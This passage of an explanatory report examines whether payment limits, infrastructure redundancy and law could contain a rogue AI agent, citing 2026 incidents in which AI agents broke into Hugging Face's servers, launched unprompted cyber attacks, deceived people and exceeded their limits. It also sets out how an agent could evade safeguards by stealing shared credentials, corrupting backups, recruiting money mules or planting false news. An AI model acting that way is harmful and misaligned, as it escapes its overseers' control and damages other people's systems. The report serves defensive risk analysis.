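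Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions pile up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its June 2026 alert, although its staff had looked into the warning.

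Knight's faulty program sent all its orders through one firm. An agent trying to cause losses could spread its orders across several brokers, each of which would check only the orders it received.

### Halting a market

An exchange can also halt trading for everyone without first identifying who is responsible. This mainly shortens containment time.

The best-known test is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1,000 points in minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official investigation. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund's program began to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which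 raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Standing offers to buy the contract fell from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard shortened the crash by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. In a separate crisis, some individual shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, but that had mostly ended by 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator restored part of what people had lost by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

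Investors who had sold at half price got nothing back, because their trades fell short of the 60% threshold. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. The pause also did not stop the program that had started the trouble, which went on selling until 2:51.

Private safeguards made matters worse. Many trading firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved too fast. This was sensible for each firm, but because many withdrew at once, few buyers remained. Regulators responded with a rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% within five minutes.

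### When nobody can reverse the transfer

All these controls require an institution that can refuse, delay or undo a transaction. Cryptocurrency has no such central institution. A network of computers records each transfer in a shared ledger, and no bank can reverse it. An agent could create an address to receive funds as easily as a person could, because no identification is required.

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on or about February 21, 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit's employees realized that something was wrong only after malicious code had sent the funds to the thieves' hidden addresses, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. By then, a faster response could only have helped to trace the money.

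The thieves dispersed the money across thousands of addresses. The FBI published some of the addresses and encouraged exchanges and other private companies to block transactions from them. The thieves still laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to figures from the analysis company Elliptic in Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. Bybit (2026) announced in August, a year and a half after the theft, that it had recovered about $48.4 million (about 3% of the stolen money) and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million (about 2%). Bangladesh Bank recovered about 20% of a much smaller sum.

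The frozen money shows that financial controls can reach some cryptocurrency. Thieves usually want to exchange it for ordinary money, and many of the companies that do this check identities and obey courts. An agent might not need to make that exchange if it could pay directly in cryptocurrency for computing power, perhaps to run more copies of itself.

Losses of this kind also vary widely in size. Fortune (2025) reported that the Bybit hack accounted for roughly 40% of the value stolen in that year's cryptocurrency heists, and that three hacks made up more than two thirds of it. The same report counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets, but these are little help in estimating how large the worst theft could be.

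### Rules for agents that pay and trade

Companies are now giving agents permission to spend money, which makes a rogue agent's payments harder to recognize. When only people made purchases, a bank could treat signs of automation as a warning, but that signal loses its value once customers use software to shop.

Card networks moved agent payments from pilots to production in 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight company. Mastercard reported in June that every European bank issuing its cards could handle Agent Pay, its system for purchases by agents. Several banks had completed live transactions using passkeys, cryptographic credentials that replace passwords. In April, Visa launched a service that connects merchants to several competing systems for agent payments.

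A passkey can show that a customer approved an agent, but not that the agent is doing what the customer wanted. A spending mandate can partly address this by recording what the agent may buy, up to what amount and until when, so that the payment system can check each purchase against it. In the damage model, a mandate is a transaction limit tailored to one task. If an agent with a $300 mandate for groceries undergoes a persona shift, it might waste the $300, but a system that enforces the mandate automatically would not let it spend more.

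Regulators are still working out the rules. In *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the UK financial system asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, announced plans for a framework. The framework will cover agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

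Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described several unsolved problems with agent payments in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, including how users consent to many transactions at once, how to settle disputes, and who is liable when an agent makes an erroneous or fraudulent payment. These problems affect whether a payment can be reversed. Customers who dispute a card payment often say they never authorized it, but that is harder to argue when their own agent paid with valid credentials. If liability stays unclear, victims may recover less after a theft by a rogue agent than after an ordinary theft.

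Breeden also said that relying on a human to check every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden's doubt about human checks is sensible given how Knight's human monitors performed, but it means that automatic limits will have to prevent most of the damage.

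The Bank of England's Breeden also warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, added that they might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee examined the same problem that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

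This would be a common-cause failure much like the one in 2010, when separate firms' precautions removed buyers from the market at the same time. Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The risk is mostly a future one, since trading firms now mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But if many trading agents relied on the same news sources, even a single rogue agent might move prices by planting a convincing false report, without placing an order that a pre-trade limit could block.

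### Borrowed identities and cheap harms

Identity checks establish who holds an account, but not whom that person is working for. Criminals have long recruited "money mules", people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. Some do it knowingly for a fee, and others believe they have an ordinary job. An agent could recruit mules by email, and they would pass the bank's checks with genuine documents. AISI's rogue agent tried similar deception on a software maintainer, without success. Recruiting mules takes time, and some of them will keep the money or go to the police, so identity checks would still slow an agent down, but they can't be relied on to keep it out of the banking system.

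An agent can also do many kinds of harm while spending almost nothing. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the false murder tip involved a payment, so banks had no transaction to block. If a company gave an agent a $100 spending limit and administrator access to all its servers, the limit would not protect the servers.

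## Does redundant infrastructure keep one failure from spreading?

If an agent wrecks a company's servers, how far the damage spreads depends largely on redundancy, or having more than one way to do an essential job. Engineers have built redundancy into power grids, hospitals and data centers for decades, mostly to cope with worn-out parts, bad weather and human error.

Spare capacity lets a second server or power station take over from one that fails, which lowers the rate of harm. Backups let people restore more, if at least one copy is out of the failure's reach, such as on a disconnected drive. Engineers also divide networks into segments with few connections between them, so that malware in one segment can't easily reach the rest. Separating the segments completely sets a firm upper limit on the damage. Manual fallbacks, such as paper records, keep part of a service running while the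 computers are down.

Power grids have a rule called the N-1 criterion. A grid with N components must keep working after it loses any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. But the grid may not survive a second loss that comes before operators have adjusted to the first. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disabled a 400-kilovolt line, which is the kind of loss the rule covers. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly and overloads began to build, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

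### Why a third safeguard may add almost nothing

Suppose three safeguards protect a system and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). This calculation is badly wrong if a single cause can disable all three.

The standard correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is perhaps the most widely used model of common-cause failure, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model divides each safeguard's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause. Beta (β) is the fraction with a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard at once. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p, this gives approximately:

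Probability that all fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The second term is 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million. The probability that all three safeguards fail together is therefore about a thousand times the result of the simple multiplication. The table gives the results for other cases in which each safeguard fails 1% of the time.

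| Failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three all fail | Four all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 333 |

If 10% of failures have causes that the safeguards share, adding a third safeguard lowers the risk by only about 7%, and a fourth makes almost no difference. Halving the shared causes would halve the risk. Spending money on making the safeguards different from one another may therefore reduce the risk far more than buying additional copies.

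Engineers usually estimate beta from checklists. A checklist in an international safety standard gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors. An older one, which scores features such as how similar and how well separated the components are, gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. These values are for industrial equipment and may be too low for an office where every computer runs the same operating system.

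Rausand and Lundteigen use the term "coupling factor" for a property that exposes several components to the same cause of failure, such as shared software, maintenance staff or location. Engineers can weaken the coupling by separating components or using different designs, but different designs add complexity and can lead to more maintenance mistakes.

Redundancy can also fail through a cascade, in which one component's failure causes the next. An overloaded power line disconnects, its load moves to a neighboring line, and that line overloads too. The beta-factor model doesn't describe cascades, so a system with a low beta can still collapse.

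### A faulty update to a security program

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that organizations use to detect attacks. Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report*. The update did not affect computers that were offline during that time, or any Mac or Linux machines.

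Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests because many of the affected organizations run critical services. Having a spare for every server did not help an airline or hospital if the spares also ran Windows with Falcon, the security software that caused the failure.

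Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by checking which of their systems still responded over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of 1,098 services with outages, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48. The measurements can't show how well staff coped without the systems or whether any patients were harmed.

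CrowdStrike removed the cause in 78 minutes, but the losses continued for days because the crashed computers stayed down until staff repaired each one by hand. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was close to normal, since the number varies by about 1% from week to week. The damage model needs to account for repair time, which in an outage can matter much more than the time needed to stop the cause.

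### How NotPetya wiped 150 copies at once

The NotPetya malware of June 2017 was a deliberate attack, probably by Russian military intelligence. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, describes how the malware spread. The attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80% of businesses in Ukraine, and tampered with its updates. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows and by collecting passwords from each computer's memory to log in to others. The passwords let it infect even machines that no longer had the flaw.

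The shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Its technology managers had warned that the company's network had too few segments. Staff had planned and budgeted a redesign, but the company never carried it out, partly because the work did not count toward the managers' pay. NotPetya therefore spread from the Ukrainian office across the world within minutes and paralyzed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, far too long to stop the spread.

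Maersk had backups of most individual servers, but it also needed its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. It had about 150 of them, synchronized so that any one could restore the others. NotPetya wiped every one that was connected. If their failures had been independent, each with a 1% chance, the chance of losing all 150 would have been one in 10³⁰⁰.

One controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Steinberg and colleagues say it was in Ghana, while Adam Banks, Maersk's former head of information security, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk's plans did not include an offline backup, so it had this one only by accident. Some variety in the company's systems also helped. Banks said the malware did not infect its Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so staff could recover data from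 backups.

Maersk's staff took orders through WhatsApp and personal email and kept records on paper. According to the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, shipping volume fell by only 20%. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job that Snabe said would normally take at least six months, as CIO Dive reported. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, or three according to Banks. Snabe put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, but Banks later put it at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

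The White House estimated total damage from the NotPetya malware at $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the attack also reduced profits at infected companies' customers that the malware had not infected, and that this fall was four times the initial one. Affected customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. This is good evidence for redundancy between companies, since a second supplier helped even when a company could do nothing about the attack itself.

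### How the Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds

The blackout of April 28, 2025, cut power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. Grid operators and regulators from across Europe concluded that it was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's briefing on their findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

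Power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a flow of energy that does no useful work but affects voltage. Many of Spain's renewable plants absorbed it in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When some of them reduced output shortly after 12:32 p.m., they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Protective equipment then began to disconnect generators. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused the next disconnection.

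At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 megawatts across several provinces. The whole Iberian grid had collapsed by 12:33:24.

Shared weaknesses helped this cascade spread. Many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs, and some disconnected too early. Spain also let voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal allowed only 420. Spain's higher limit left little or no margin before generators shut off, so different plants were likely to fail under almost the same conditions.

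The automatic defenses cut off customers as intended but could not stop a rise in voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report. Engineers had designed the defenses mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. The equipment that could have lowered the voltage had only about 58% of its capacity connected at 12:32 because operators had to switch it on by hand.

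Only some kinds of redundancy would have helped prevent the Iberian blackout. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling Spain's power links to other countries would not have prevented it (*Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, The Sun Malaysia). The investigators' simulations showed that a larger reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented it.

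Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It blamed power plants for disconnecting when they should not have and for failing to control voltage, and reported that its own equipment had worked correctly. The European investigation supports much of this criticism of the plants, but it found no single cause and listed the manual switching among the contributing factors. The European account is more credible because Red Eléctrica was assessing its own performance.

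The failure stopped near the French border, where protective devices disconnected the lines between Spain and France. Only a small area of France lost power, briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. France and Morocco could then help restart the Iberian grid, and the first line from France was live again 11 minutes after the blackout began. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that operators finished restoring the transmission grid in Portugal at 12:22 a.m., after roughly 12 hours, and in Spain at about 4 a.m., after roughly 15.5 hours.

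### An adversary can choose what fails

An attacker can search for weak points, which nobody was doing when the CrowdStrike update went out or the Iberian voltage rose. Engineers applying the N-1 criterion to a grid with 1,000 components can check all 1,000 possible single losses, but there are 499,500 possible pairs. If one pair in 10,000 would cause the grid to collapse, two simultaneous random faults would almost certainly not cause a collapse, but an attacker would need to find and disable only one of about 50 dangerous pairs.

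The same problem affects the beta-factor model. Beta is estimated from unintended failures, so it says little about what an adversary could do. The more important number is the chance that the adversary finds a shared weakness and can reach it. If a rogue agent has a one-in-five chance of stealing a password that controls all three safeguards, the chance that they fail together is at least one in five, even if the same failure would happen by accident only once in a thousand times. The agents that attacked Hugging Face benefited from this kind of weakness when one stolen credential gave them access to several server clusters.

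NotPetya's creators did choose a shared component, a tax program that most Ukrainian businesses used. The malware then spread indiscriminately and even hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's own state-owned companies. It probably did less damage to Maersk than an intelligent intruder could have. An agent with days inside the network could have mapped the domain controllers, noticed that one was offline and waited for it to reconnect before attacking. It could also have corrupted the backups first.

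An adversary still has to do all this without being noticed, and good design can make the work much harder. If two safeguards run different software, the agent needs a flaw in each. It needs a person's help to reach a backup drive kept in a locked cabinet with no network connection. Redundancy protects much better against an agent when it comes from separating systems than from adding connected copies.

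### Recovery, and who has to be left to carry it out

People who think society would contain a rogue agent can reasonably reply that all three systems recovered, and that a failure people repair in days does far less harm than a permanent one. Maersk's recovery also depended less on luck than the story of the surviving drive suggests. Banks estimated that the drive saved up to four weeks, so without it Maersk would probably still have recovered, but later and at greater cost.

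Each recovery depended on people and equipment that the failure had not reached. Maersk brought in 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, according to Banks. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help CrowdStrike's customers, and Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to help restore its grid. If one agent damages one company or one region, the rest of the world can usually help. An attack on many places at once would leave fewer people and less equipment to help each of them.

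These recoveries also faced no active attacker. CrowdStrike had already withdrawn its update, and nobody was steering NotPetya toward the servers that Maersk rebuilt. An agent that still had access could attack restored systems or the staff's communications. Even without an attacker, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed, and voice communications broke down at power plants and local network companies. The investigators recommended realistic restart tests every three years and communications that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks.

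Restoring a service does not undo all the harm. Officials attributed eight deaths to the Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that 167 more people died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it than expected from earlier years. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. They also found none in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

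### Defending infrastructure against AI

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that AI tools are increasingly able to find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and water utilities. Nouri proposes defensive AI that learns what normal operation looks like and responds to anything unusual, such as an odd voltage pattern at a substation. The essay argues for building such systems but does not measure how well today's infrastructure would withstand an attack.

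The Iberian blackout lends some support to the proposal, since the grid collapsed too quickly for people to intervene. But a defensive system fast enough to help would have to act without waiting for approval, so a mistake by the system could cause an outage. Nouri recognizes that attackers might tamper with these models and wants utilities to harden them. But if most utilities bought the same model, a flaw that hardening missed could disable all their defenses at once, much as one faulty update to Falcon disabled computers around the world.

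## What can the law do about an AI agent that breaks it?

The law mostly depends on having someone to hold responsible, whereas a payment limit or an offline backup works even if nobody knows whose agent is attacking. The law protects people in three ways. Deterrence relies on the threat of punishment, which works on anyone who cares about being punished. Incapacitation stops offenders from offending again, usually by locking them up. Compensation makes whoever caused a loss pay the victim.

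An AI agent can't go to prison, and it has no money to take. The threat of being shut down might deter it, but it has little to lose because an instance usually stops when its task ends anyway. Stopping an agent is physically easy, since someone can turn off the computer it runs on, but a court has to order the developer, the operator or the hosting company to do that. Compensation also has to come from people or companies because an AI agent is not a legal person, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) pointed out after the attack on Hugging Face.

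In the damage model, deterrence reduces the number of incidents by making developers more careful, and a shutdown order can shorten containment time. Compensation moves the loss from the victim to the developer but does not undo any of the damage, so the servers still have to be rebuilt.

The law can also do little until someone identifies the people behind an agent. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before it learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. If an agent moved to stolen computers, its victims could still sue the developer, but an order to the developer would not shut the agent down.

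### Hacking laws require intent

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that prosecutors could rely on a provision about recklessness instead. They argue that a company might be disregarding a known risk if it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. They cite Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

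That theory may fail. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless. Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a test. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

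Companies are advised to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Following this advice might make companies think harder before they disable a safeguard, or it might only lead them to keep better records.

British law has a similar difficulty. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who cause or carry out an unauthorized act, and the law firm HSF Kramer thinks this may include using an agent. But the person must know about the unauthorized act, and the law's recklessness test applies only to the harm that follows. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, sees a possible gap in the law because it is unclear whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be a crime.

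Some people want harsher penalties for developers. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research company World Wide Worx, told Mawson that only guardrails with serious consequences, "like jail time", would work. Under present law, prosecutors would struggle to jail anyone for an attack that nobody intended, so legislators would probably have to create a new offense.

### What victims can claim

Victims can sue for negligence without proving intent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. HSF Kramer expects courts to apply the familiar principles of duty, breach and causation to agents.

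California has also ruled out one defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue under Civil Code section 1714.46 that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. In a case like Hugging Face's, foreseeability would probably be the main dispute. OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented, but a plaintiff could point to its June 27 alert and to the agents' takeover of an internal service on July 5. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's own configuration mistake made the damage worse.

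An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer knew nothing about it. HSF Kramer notes that nobody has tested whether courts will treat AI agents the same way. If they did, victims would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

Product liability can also make a company pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land (2026), but that case concerns ChatGPT, not rogue agents. Strict liability fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because OpenAI was running its agents in an internal test, not selling them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like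 Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and for computing power to build defenses, according to TechSpot.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

Government officials have been more aggressive. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A Republican-led Senate investigation followed (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). California served its subpoena on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).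 Delaware's Department of Justice also issued a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

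According to the complaint, OpenAI has already told California's investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knows of.

The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the two defendants, the company and its foundation, to each pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer. An order to change OpenAI's practices might matter more than either sum because it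 could affect how the company runs every later test.

California also argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to bear the cost of defending themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. Developers who rely on societal defenses are asking the public to bear that cost, whether or not the defenses work.

### Reporting deadlines are too slow to stop an attack

Several laws require someone to report a serious incident. HSF Kramer describes the European rules in the table below.

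| Law | Who reports | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
| EU and UK data protection law | Organizations responsible for exposed personal data | 72 hours, where feasible |
| EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Organizations it covers, after a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice and a month for a final report |
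| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | No fixed period, but "without undue delay" |

Incident reports can arrive too late to limit the damage. The agents at Hugging Face went from one worker to administrative access in under 13 hours, and the agent that wiped PocketOS's data took nine seconds. A reporting period also normally starts only when someone discovers the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were responsible, a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Any deadline counted from that day would have been too late to stop the intrusion, whether it was one minute, 72 hours (July 23) or 15 days (August 4).

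Operators can respond much faster than the law requires. AISI ended its tests soon after detecting its agents' attacks and disabled all users' access to the models later that day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI followed its own emergency procedures and did not have to wait for a court or regulator.

SB 53 may not require developers to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. As enacted, it counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

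Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted a search in which Anthropic found intrusions by its own models, so victims could replace stolen credentials. SB 53 reports instead go to California's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymized summaries, so other developers may learn less from them.

### Damages that nobody can pay

Liability is supposed to make companies take precautions by charging them for the harm they cause. This stops working if the harm exceeds what the company can pay, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem.

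Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion and runs agents with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $2 million, because it can't pay more than it has. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would prevent an average of $250 million in harm a year but save the developer only $1 million. A developer that cared only about its own money would not buy the safeguard.

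If the worst possible harm were $2 billion, the developer would have to pay for all of it and would therefore have the right incentive. Liability is thus a reasonable way to reduce ordinary losses, but a weak way to prevent the rare disasters that determine whether the damage has a limit.

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as many do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to demand better safeguards. But insurers have limited funds and would probably refuse to cover a loss of $500 billion. Criminal law has an advantage here if legislators can solve the problem of intent, because a threat of prison does not depend on the defendant's wealth.

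Experts had doubts about legal measures even before the attacks of 2026. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, describes a Delphi study, in which panelists answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more skeptical about the feasibility of most of them over the three rounds.

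The panel thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards. It thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The study is useful evidence that no legal measure had wide expert confidence, but the panel was small and judged political prospects as well as effectiveness. The panel also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. California and New York have since passed their own laws, which fits RAND's suggestion that progress may depend on the states.

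### Agents that obey the law

If the law can't punish an agent, developers could try to build agents that obey the law without the threat of punishment. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them rights. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. The proposal covers high-stakes settings, especially government, and core areas of law such as constitutional and criminal law. One of their main fears is "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controlled them.

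Earlier proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. A law-following agent could also check whether an action is legal before taking it, which would avoid the delays of courts and reporting deadlines.

Laws are often vague, and they differ between countries. An agent might refuse legitimate work out of excessive caution, or it might look for loopholes. Many crimes also depend on what the offender knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system. Some laws are unjust, and an obedient agent could help a government enforce them. Limiting an agent's legal duties to core areas reduces these problems but does not remove them.

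The proposal is also limited as a defense against rogue agents because it depends on training, and an agent that has gone rogue may have stopped following the law too. Knowing the relevant facts may not be enough either, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Law-following training would probably make rogue agents rarer without limiting what one could do.

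### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose a way to deter AI systems themselves. They consider future systems that make long-term plans and have goals people don't share. They argue that people and such systems would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI system that profited from trade would then have a reason to keep the peace. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety.

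For example, suppose each side gains 3 points in every round of peaceful trade. A surprise attack gains the attacker 4 points once, but both sides fight from then on and gain only 1 point a round. If there is only one round, attacking gains more. If each round is followed by another with probability *d*, peace gains each side a total of 3/(1 − *d*) points on average, and attacking gains the attacker 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace gains at least as much as attacking when *d* is one third or more.

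The result depends on the agent expecting a future it cares about. An instance that expects to stop when its task ends has a *d* close to zero, so the promise of later trade gives it almost no reason to hold back. Copies make deterrence even harder. If thousands of instances share one bank account and one of them commits fraud, a fine takes money from all the others, while the guilty instance may no longer be running.

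Property rights would also weaken the first premise of the containment argument, that one agent has limited resources. An AI system could use its earnings to pay victims, but it could also use them to buy computing power and run more copies of itself. The gains from trade might disappear if AI systems could do for themselves everything people now do for them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights have limits as a safety measure.

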